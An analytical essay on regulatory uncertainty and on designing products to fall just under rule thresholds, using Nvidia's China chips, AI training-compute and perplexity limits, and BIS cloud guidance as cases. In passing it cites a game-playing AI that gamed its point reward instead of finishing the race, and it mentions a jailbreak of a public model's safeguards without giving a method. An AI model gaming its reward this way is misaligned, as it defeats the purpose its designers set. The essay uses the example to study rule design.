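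Exporters have faced a rule whose text was clear but whose enforcement was in doubt. In June 2025, a month after BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, said the safest advice was still to comply with the rules as published. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes her telling BIS, "Either fix it or don't." Laird noted that senior officials wanted heavier penalties and had considered allowing more time to bring cases. BIS's announcement had made D smaller, but not zero, and a cautious exporter might still decide that obeying was worth the cost. It is unknown how many clients took such advice. The Huawei case provides better evidence of what exporters did, since Western Digital and Toshiba halted sales that Seagate continued.

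### The argument that vague rules chill lawful work

Industry groups often use this reasoning to argue against vague rules. If companies stay well within an unclear limit, they give up business that the drafters never meant to stop, and the customers who lose out usually don't know why. The agency sees the violations it prevents but not the lawful sales that never happened, so it has little reason to correct the rule.

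The Semiconductor Industry Association made a specific version of this complaint about BIS's May 2025 guidance, which warned that companies might break the law if they took "any action with respect to" certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. Aaron Woolf, the association's director of global policy for economic security, told the same meeting that lawyers could read "with respect to" in different ways. A company selling ordinary, uncontrolled goods often cannot tell whether its customer uses such chips, so it cannot be sure that a routine sale is legal. Laird added that large firms could hire people to work through hundreds of pages of rules but small ones were struggling. If that is right, vagueness may push business towards the companies with the biggest legal departments.

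This argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. An industry group has an interest in emphasising lost sales, and Woolf described confusion rather than particular deals that members had abandoned. Companies can also dislike uncertainty without becoming more careful. Baker and Raskolnikov consider an agency that pursues the worst violations first. A vaguer rule makes a company more likely to turn out to have missed the standard by a wide margin, and so to be pursued. The company is also more likely to have exceeded the standard by a wide margin, but it gets no reward for that. Greater uncertainty therefore costs the company money even if its conduct hardly changes. Baker and Raskolnikov think this explains why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable rules to get them.

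They also describe a case in which companies should prefer vagueness. If a company needs advance approval from a cautious regulator that approves only plans that easily satisfy the law, an uncertain standard gives the company some chance that the regulator will decide the law requires very little. A company that complains about vagueness therefore expects to lose from it, but has not necessarily become more careful.

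Vague rules may do some good. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) observe that a precise standard encourages companies to take the same amount of care even when their costs differ widely, while a vaguer one leads companies with lower costs to take more care. They also argue that people sensibly judge what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, so someone who can take care at low cost expects a stricter standard. A developer with an efficient testing team might therefore honestly expect a stricter standard than a competitor whose tests are slow, and the competitor's laxer reading would not prove bad faith.

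### Which side AI developers are likely to be on

For an AI developer, x should include only the work it does because of the obligation. Most developers would do some testing of their models anyway, since a public failure is bad for business. The cost of the extra work includes engineers' time, computing power and, probably most important, delay.

Suppose a developer thinks the law probably requires another month of testing, which it expects would cost $50 million in sales, and the largest possible fine is $5 million. Even if the authorities were certain to detect the shortfall, the expected penalty would be at most $5 million, so the developer would save money by releasing on time. It would make the same choice if the law explicitly required the extra month. Clearer wording can move a company from doing nothing to complying only if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of complying.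 Since statutes cap the fines that back developers' frameworks, this could limit what better drafting can achieve.

The fine is only part of D. A developer caught breaking its own safety promises could also lose business customers, government contracts or staff, and might provoke a stricter law. Reputation matters to some large companies. In November 2026 a US bank regulator reported that the nine largest American banks had denied services over reputation risk, although experts who spoke to Compliance Week for *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the report. But a dispute over whether "large-scale" deployment includes a particular internal use is harder to follow than the news that a bank served a criminal, so a developer with a defensible reading may lose very little reputation. Interpretive latitude therefore lowers this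 part of D too.

Caution that delays a release costs more when releasing first is valuable. A month's delay may cost little when no competitor is close, but a lot when a rival is about to launch. A developer could therefore interpret obligations broadly when they don't affect the launch date, for example by publishing a longer safety report, and narrowly when they do. It might also classify a model as dangerous out of caution if the safeguards this would require were already in place. An outsider would then see the same company as careful or evasive depending on which obligation they examined.

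To place a particular developer, one would need to estimate both sides of the comparison:

- **How uncertain the requirement is.** Davis, in *Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, suggests asking people how they expect hypothetical legal disputes to end. One could ask lawyers and safety engineers, separately, how much testing a given clause requires for a described model. The spread of their answers would give a rough σ. The developer's own staff should answer too, because its decision depends on what they believe.
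- **What compliance costs.** Internal launch plans would show how many days an obligation adds, and sales forecasts would show what those days are worth. The second figure matters more in a close race.
- **The chance of detection.** An auditor could compile a list of known departures from the framework and check how many of them outsiders had discovered. A count of public scandals alone would leave out every shortfall that stayed secret.
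- **The full sanction.** Besides the legal maximum, this means lost contracts, departing staff and any fall in the company's value after a credible accusation. A fall after a failed product launch would not count, even if an accusation came out the same week.

Most of these figures are private, but outsiders can learn something from how a developer responds when an authority clarifies a rule. In the worked example, a company with σ = 10 reduces its effort from 120 to 100 once it knows the exact requirement. A company with σ = 50 raises its effort from 0 to 120 if it learns enough to lower σ to 10. If the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of compliance, clarification has no effect. So a developer that does less after a clarification was probably over-complying, and one that does more had probably been doing little because the rule was unclear. The test works only if the clarified obligation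 is neither stricter nor looser than the developer expected.

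## The view that precise rules are designed around

If companies do too little because they cannot tell what an obligation requires, one remedy is to state the requirement as a number. Sceptics of precise drafting doubt that this helps for long, because a company that knows the exact threshold can redesign its product so that the rule does not apply, without having to argue about what the rule means.

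Designing a product to fall just within a limit is different from reading a rule narrowly, because nobody disputes what the rule means. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, developed a chip for China with an official performance score of 2,368 when one of the limits was 2,400. Sceptics of precise rules conclude that some obligations should remain standards, because a word like "reasonable" has no exact threshold that a company can design a product around.

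### When to settle a rule's content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two as a choice of when to work out what the law requires. An agency that writes a rule does this work before anyone acts. Under a standard, each company does it when deciding how to act, and a court does it again afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and apply. Suppose an agency would have to spend $2 million to find the right limit, and a company would pay $20,000 for advice on what a standard requires but only $2,000 to look up the rule. The rule would save $18,000 per decision and recover its cost after about 110 decisions. Exporters make many similar shipments, so a rule suits them. AI developers release far fewer models, and each differs from the last, which strengthens the case for a standard.

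Kaplow also argued that companies are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act, which favours rules. Rules can also take circumstances into account. A speed limit that varied with the weather and traffic would still be a rule, and it would fit the aim of safe driving better than a single number does.

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, accepted that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but argued that broad principles can give more when the field is complex and changing and the sums are large. Companies find the gaps between detailed rules, the regulator adds rules to fill them, and the added rules create new boundaries to exploit. Eventually even an honest company can't tell how the rules as a whole apply to it.

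Some of Braithwaite's evidence came from nursing homes. American inspectors had several hundred detailed rules to apply, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards and agreed with one another more closely. The Americans could not check every rule, so they concentrated on different ones. This is good evidence that detail can reduce certainty, but the inspectors visited the homes and discussed what they saw. A company that interprets a broad principle on its own has no such check. Braithwaite preferred to make the principle binding and use detailed rules as examples of it.

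*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains why numerical rules in particular go wrong. Lawmakers often cannot define what they care about, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes with it. The article borrows its central idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers tried to train a program to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, but the program earned more by driving in circles and collecting bonuses than by finishing the race. The article calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve its purpose in a similar way. Such a rule may be underinclusive, missing conduct it should cover, or overinclusive, covering conduct it shouldn't.

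The rules in the article's examples fell short for different reasons. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to get around this wording with missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they never counted as being in orbit. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because Congress wrongly expected digital tape to become the usual way of copying music at home, and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. A court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, which copied its music from a computer.

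Companies can also exploit standards. If what is "reasonable" depends on what precautions cost, a company can exaggerate its costs, which it knows much better than the regulator does. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments begin with high-level principles for the most advanced AI models, watch closely how developers comply, and quickly build up their own expertise. Governments would then probably write more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. The close oversight is essential because without it, a developer would be free to choose the cheapest reading of a principle such as "test adequately".

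### How Nvidia designed chips to the export limits

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The data-transfer condition made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

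A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss less. Its A100 met both. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed but a slower data link of 400 GB/s, and later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

The H800's slow links turned out to be only a small handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained V3, a model that competed with the best American ones of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had worked hard to get around the slow links.

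BIS replaced the limits in October 2023. It dropped the link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

Chip makers usually count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of 2. BIS uses the highest theoretical result but ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so quoting the speed at a lower precision does not help the maker. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 change, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

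A maker could still have sold several small chips, each below the TPP limit, to do the work of one large chip. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. The H20 is the same size, but much of its processing is switched off, so its density is only about 2.9.

Under the lowest limits for data-centre chips, a chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 did not meet the first test because its TPP was 1.3% below the limit, or the second because its density was about 9% below the limit.

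| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | How it relates to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Met both conditions of October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Below the 2022 link limit; covered from October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Met both conditions of October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Below the 2022 link limit; covered from October 2023 |
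| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Just below the October 2023 limits |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Nvidia designed chips to fall just within the limits of both rules. The A800 and H800 kept all the processing performance of the A100 and H100, but the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's. A Chinese developer that wanted to train a large model was therefore much worse off under the second rule. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia kept raising its production targets for the H20 but earned lower margins on it.

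The H20 could read from its memory faster than the H100, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a finished model. TPP does not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with the same memory or link bandwidth.

In 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies against redesigning a chip around a cut line. If the result could still do AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which quotes this warning, credits BIS with acting quickly because the agency waived the usual 30-day wait and put the 2023 rule into effect within a week of announcing it. But the A800 had been on sale for most of a year by then, and the H20 stayed on sale even longer. A company can make a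 lot of money in the time an agency takes to notice a redesign and write a new rule.

BIS next relaxed the controls in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It had presumed that it would refuse licences to export these advanced chips to China, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit a chip that already existed.

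BIS also made it harder to design a new chip to fit under these limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and an independent American laboratory must confirm its specifications before export. The chip must be below both limits, so lowering only one of the two measured features does not help the exporter. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a cap on total TPP. Even a chip that meets all the numerical limits needs a licence, and other conditions are standards, such as "sufficient" American supply and "rigorous" checks on customers.

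### A limit on rented computing power

A limit on individual computers does little if buyers can link smaller ones together. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the US government restricted exports in 1991 of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, eventually to 85 billion, as foreign computers improved. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using this measure until 2006.

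BIS faced a similar problem when it wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Its stated aim in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to deny companies from China and certain other countries enough rented computing power to train or run advanced models. BIS defined the "significant" computing power that triggers the licence requirement as more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

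If BIS had counted each building separately, an operator could have served the same Chinese customer from two buildings with 700 H100s each. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including through digital links. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by simply splitting chips between buildings, but it also restores some of the room for interpretation that the 12,000,000 figure had removed. Two sites might share security systems and staff but never run a job together. A customer might rent from two unrelated operators and connect the chips itself. Lawyers can argue about whether either arrangement is a unified whole.

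Morrison Foerster published its advice on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. It told operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power serving Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could use that advice to stay below the threshold or to comply, since one that mixes all its customers on the same machines may not know how much computing power it supplies to the Chinese ones. An operator that wanted an accurate count would apply for a licence when its total passed the threshold, while one designing around the rule would open another unlinked site.

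The threshold still limits what a company can do. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 760 similar chips running continuously would take about five months to train it. V3 was an impressive model in 2024 but is far behind the best of late 2026. A company that stayed just under the threshold at one site could train a useful model without a licence, but would struggle to train a leading one unless it could combine many sites.

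### Counting the operations used to train a model

Lawmakers have used similar numbers for AI models themselves, in the form of training-compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model before a rule applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which triggers extra duties.

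One figure is ten times the other, though they look similar. At 40% of their theoretical speed, a plausible rate for a well-run project, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this approach, arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can test a model only once it exists. But the paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as an initial filter.

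The main difficulty is that developers keep needing less computation and money to reach a given level of capability. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over time, a fixed threshold misses more capable models, while cheaper chips let more developers cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* doubts that the numbers will stay useful for this reason. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the EU threshold, yet it competed with much more expensive models. There is no sign that DeepSeek chose that size to avoid European law, since it had few chips and good reason to use them efficiently.

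Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that compute thresholds might encourage firms to build more efficient but less transparent models, or to move their computing to countries with weaker laws. Both are predictions, and the first would be hard to confirm because efficiency saves developers money whatever the law requires. A clearer way to avoid a threshold on training compute is to use less compute in training and let the model reason for longer each time it answers a question, since the threshold doesn't cover compute used for answering.

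The EU also has to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, the second company generally takes on a provider's duties for its modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company could use 1.9 × 10^25 to modify it and stay below the one-third line, even though that is almost twice the amount that would bring a new model under the systemic-risk rules. The test spares companies that make small changes, as the Commission intended, but it measures the size of a change by the compute used. A modification that removes a model's safeguards with little compute could matter much more than one that uses a lot to teach it Portuguese.

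Supporters of thresholds mostly answer that a number should determine which models are examined, but not what happens after that. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute to select models, then testing them for dangerous capabilities to determine the rules for their release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that lawmakers need a way to update the figure. The EU follows part of this advice. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model is not one. This gives developers less reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24, but those below the threshold cannot be sure they are exempt from the extra duties.

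### The proposal to limit perplexity

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

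Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability p that it assigned to each piece that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it gives one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a proxy because it measures a result. A developer that discovers a more efficient method would reach a perplexity limit sooner, whereas under a compute threshold it could build a stronger model before reaching the limit.

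Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

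A developer near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the money into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. Nvidia did something similar with the A800, reducing the feature that BIS measured while keeping the performance that customers wanted. A developer could also leave out of training the kinds of text on which it expected to be tested, so that the model's score would understate its abilities. Secret test passages would make it harder to leave out the right text, but would not stop developers from shifting to reinforcement learning.

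### Whether the company or the proxy is at fault

On this view, a company that stays just under a limit has obeyed the rule. A driver who does 54 miles an hour where the limit is 55 has not evaded anything, and nobody asks whether the driver respected the limit's purpose. If BIS punished companies for selling chips that scored 2,368, 2,400 would no longer be the limit, and exporters would lose the certainty that makes precise rules useful. Blaming Nvidia for the A800 therefore distracts from BIS's mistake, which was to write a rule that a chip could avoid just by having slower links.

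Where the blame lies matters because the remedies differ. A better number would have prevented the A800. But if a company will find a way round any number, the regulator also needs a standard, such as a clause against avoidance.

One way to judge a proxy is by what the redesigned product can still do. BIS wanted to restrict the training of advanced AI, but DeepSeek trained advanced AI on H800s, so the 2022 proxy was poor. The H20 is a harder case because it was weak for training but good for running models. The 2023 proxy therefore restricted training much better than it restricted running models.

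A company's intentions are easier to judge by considering what it would have made without the rule. Nvidia had little reason to switch off most of a large, expensive chip except to get below the export limits. DeepSeek would have wanted an efficient model anyway. Engineering records could settle less obvious cases, especially if they showed that a company had tested how much useful performance it could keep while lowering the official score. Such records would prove that the company designed its product around the limit, and would also show the regulator which quantity it should have measured.

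Outsiders can also look for products that cluster just below a limit. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a single model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 means nothing, but ten such models and none slightly above the limit would be hard to explain by chance. This works better for chips than for models because chip makers publish their chips' speeds, while outside estimates of a model's training compute can easily be wrong by more than its distance from the limit.

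The most useful test is to improve the proxy and see what companies do. After the rules changed in October 2023, Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just within the limit, so the first episode was not just the result of one carelessly written condition. But the better proxy forced Nvidia to give up 85% of the H100's processing performance, when a year earlier it had given up none.

AI developers that write their own safety frameworks have less right to blame the proxy when a rule fails. Nvidia did not choose TPP, whereas OpenAI chose the three benchmarks that decide whether it treats a model as a high cybersecurity risk. A developer that chooses a poor test and then releases a model scoring just below the threshold has obeyed its own rule, but it is also responsible for the rule's failure.

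## The view that guidance settles what rules mean, tested on cloud computing

Experienced companies usually read an obligation alongside the agency's FAQs, its letters to other companies and its past settlements, whether the obligation sets a number or uses a word like "adequate". On the fourth view, what a rule requires in practice depends on this material, so answering companies' questions better would have more effect than improving the rule's wording.

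Much of the theory behind this view comes from *Regulatory Conversations* (2002), by the British legal scholar Julia Black. She argued that people can apply a rule consistently only if they share an understanding of its terms and purpose, and that regulators, companies and their advisers build this understanding by talking to one another. A vague standard can be quite predictable once they share this understanding. Even a precise rule can puzzle people who lack it, which is why BIS had to explain to foundries how to count transistors.

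### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

Many companies follow guidance they dislike, even if it doesn't bind them. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Nicholas Parrillo, an American law professor, interviewed 135 people from agencies, companies and other organisations to find out why. A company that needs an agency's permission to sell something usually does what the guidance describes, because arguing takes time and the agency can wait. A company that deals with the same officials year after year wants them to trust it. Where penalties are severe, few companies want to test the agency's reading in court. Many large companies also employ compliance staff who argue for following guidance out of professional habit.

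Officials find guidance hard to abandon too. If they make an exception for one company, its competitors complain, and companies that have planned around a published answer object when it changes. Interviews are better for finding such reasons than for measuring how often each one is decisive. But the reasons fit exporters well, because exporters apply for licences repeatedly and risk losing their export privileges. The reasons fit AI developers less well, because developers don't normally need permission to release a model.

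Cloud computing is a good test of this view because BIS has answered one question about it in several legal forms, from a letter to a single company in 2009 to a binding regulation in 2026. The question is whether anyone has exported a controlled computer or program when someone abroad uses it over the internet. The answer depends on whether "export" means sending the item or providing the use of it. The definition in the EAR predates the modern internet and assumes physical shipments, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The law firm gives the example of software in a German data centre that an engineer in Brazil can use instantly. The software never moves, but the engineer gets nearly everything a shipment would have provided.

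### The 2009 opinion on renting out computing power

In October 2008, an unnamed cloud provider asked BIS five questions. The main one was whether the EAR cover providing computing power if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. BIS replied in January 2009 that they do not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. A provider would still be exporting if it sent the user controlled software or an unpublished manual on how to use the service.

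The provider also asked whether it was the exporter of whatever its customers produced. Suppose an engineer in France rents American computers to simulate a turbine blade and downloads the results, which include controlled technical data. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States and have the authority of a party that receives the "primary benefit" of the transaction. The engineer receives that benefit but is outside the United States, and the provider does not receive it. BIS concluded that neither was the exporter unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent, so controlled data could leave the country with no one counting as its exporter.

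BIS held that cloud providers are still subject to a separate section of the EAR, which forbids Americans to provide services that they know will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the section applies only if the provider knows its services will be used this way, and the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran. BIS added that providers need not ask about customers' nationality.

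One answer concerned a rule that already restricted remote use. Under a licence exception called APP, exporters could ship certain computers without an individual licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had neither physical nor "computational" access to them. The provider argued that a cloud moves work between machines automatically, so nobody could tell whether a particular user was on a restricted one. BIS agreed, saying that the condition was intended for individual systems with identifiable users and did not apply where a customer might use several systems at once and nobody could distinguish them.

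BIS could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts and said that a provider should not connect a restricted computer to the cloud if it cannot keep forbidden users off it. That reading would have cost providers money, whereas BIS's reading let them escape the condition by pooling their machines. A company with an obvious interest in the answer had described the technology and proposed the interpretation that BIS adopted. BIS may still have been right, since the company probably did understand cloud computing better. But the case shows how a company can influence the official reading of a rule as well as its own.

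BIS warned that it had relied on the company's description and that different facts might bring different obligations. A company training a large AI model now typically rents an identifiable block of chips for weeks, so the provider knows which machines the customer is using. BIS's reason for setting aside the APP condition does not apply to that arrangement, but its main reason for exempting the service still does, because the provider ships nothing.

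### Foreign administrators and software that nobody downloads

The 2011 opinion dealt with providers' own staff. Under the EAR, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, although nothing crosses a border. A provider asked whether it needed licences for foreign network administrators who might see customers' controlled data. BIS said it did not, because the provider was not the exporter of the data and so could not be making a deemed export.

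Lawyers noticed a flaw in this argument. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the whole point of a deemed export is that a person can make one without exporting anything in the ordinary sense. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, agreed that the conclusion seemed at odds with the concept, and added that if neither the provider nor its administrator was an exporter, the only party left to hold responsible was the company that had put its data in the cloud. One of the blog's readers found it odd that the provider had not asked about its customers' liability, though a provider has less reason than its customers to want an answer to that question.

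In 2014 a company asked BIS whether the 2009 reasoning applied to "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The company also asked whether it needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use controlled encryption software this way. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS answered that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software" and no basis for requiring a licence. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context", but didn't explain when.

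Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist" view. Someone abroad who uses Photoshop on an American server can do everything someone with a downloaded copy can, perhaps with a slight delay. The post predicted that cloud providers would welcome BIS's approach, but warned that readers might mistake it for a complete answer. The Treasury Department enforces separate sanctions, under which providing the same program to a user in Iran could be an illegal export of a service.

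The 2014 opinion also shows how a letter to one company can become something like a precedent. BIS described its answer as consistent with the 2009 letter and extended that letter's reasoning from computing power to software, so lawyers could reasonably expect it to build on its earlier letters again.

### How cloud companies relied on the opinions

DeButts (2014) told software providers that the third opinion "completes the picture" of how they could serve foreign customers without an export licence. Latham & Watkins later credited the 2014 opinion with allowing online software to grow rapidly, because sellers did not have to treat every customer interaction as a potential export. The firm also listed the opinions' limits, including that they depended on particular facts and that BIS never intended them as comprehensive rules for the cloud.

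Customers had a harder time because BIS's answers generally left them responsible for the controlled data they uploaded. López-Casero advised them to have providers agree to keep data in named countries and away from foreign administrators, and suggested that providers offer to keep a customer's work on servers in the United States. But many providers would not or could not say where they stored data, and no contract could transfer the customer's liability to the provider. Much of the practical response to BIS's guidance therefore consisted of contracts between companies, as each tried to manage the risk BIS had assigned to it.

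Companies also quoted the guidance back to the agency. In late 2023, BIS was considering limits on remote access to advanced AI chips. In formal comments, the software industry group BSA (2023) reminded BIS that the agency had historically treated cloud services as involving no export, and summarised the old opinions as evidence. BIS's letters had guided the industry, which then used them to argue against changing course. Parrillo described this kind of two-way pressure.

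Under the opinions, cloud providers could do what they already wanted, so none of this shows that companies will follow guidance against their interests. A company that exploits every ambiguity would have relied on the opinions just as eagerly. A better test is whether companies follow guidance when doing so means giving up business.

### The 2025 statement on training AI models

The chip controls of October 2022 generally let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely in countries where data centres could obtain them without a licence. Latham & Watkins says this became known as the "cloud loophole". The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to give BIS power over remote access, but it stalled in the Senate.

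On 13 May 2025, BIS published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it called an "update" to earlier advisory opinions. It did not name the opinions or withdraw any of them. Instead it relied on "catch-all" controls, which cover otherwise permitted transactions if a party knows that they will assist weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS said that three kinds of activity might need a licence:

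- shipping advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries;
- putting chips that a provider already owns to that use;
- providing support or services, as an American, for such training.

The second of these extended the idea of a transfer. The EAR regulate transfers within a foreign country, and BIS reminded readers that these include a change in an item's end use or end user. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore make a regulated transfer by taking on a new customer, without moving its chips. This allowed BIS to regulate some remote use without saying that remote use is an export.

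BIS was less clear about how much the exporter had to know. In its introductory sentence, it said that a licence might be necessary when there is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. In its descriptions of the three activities, however, it mentioned only knowledge that the chips would train models for a company headquartered in one of the listed countries. The natural reading of the two together is that a licence might be necessary only if a provider knows both things, so it could keep training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without one. But BIS also said it had determined that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" military uses, and a cautious lawyer might wonder whether officials would infer the military purpose from the customer's nationality.

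BIS also warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List for training models that could support such military uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A provider might therefore be right about what the law required and still lose its supply of American chips. Parrillo's account predicts that companies will comply with an agency that has this kind of power, whatever they think of its legal reasoning.

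There is little direct evidence of whether they did. In January 2026, when BIS relaxed its policy on chips such as the H200, it required applicants to list any planned remote users from China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In November it set a deadline for data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to such companies. BIS evidently believed that this business had continued through eighteen months of non-binding warnings. Much of it may have been compatible with the 2025 statement, which did not cover running a finished model and which a company could read as not covering civilian training.

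### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went much further in an is-informed letter to the AI developer Anthropic. The letter concerned Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had given only to selected users, and Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that attackers might use. Anthropic said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on sale for months.

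Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

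The department cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos 5's reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knew of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

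The department also treated access through an API as a controlled "release". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. This looks very like the arrangement in the 2014 opinion. BIS still had all three cloud opinions on its website, and companies across the industry had relied on them for years. Mayer Brown thought the department was claiming a power that Congress was still debating whether to grant.

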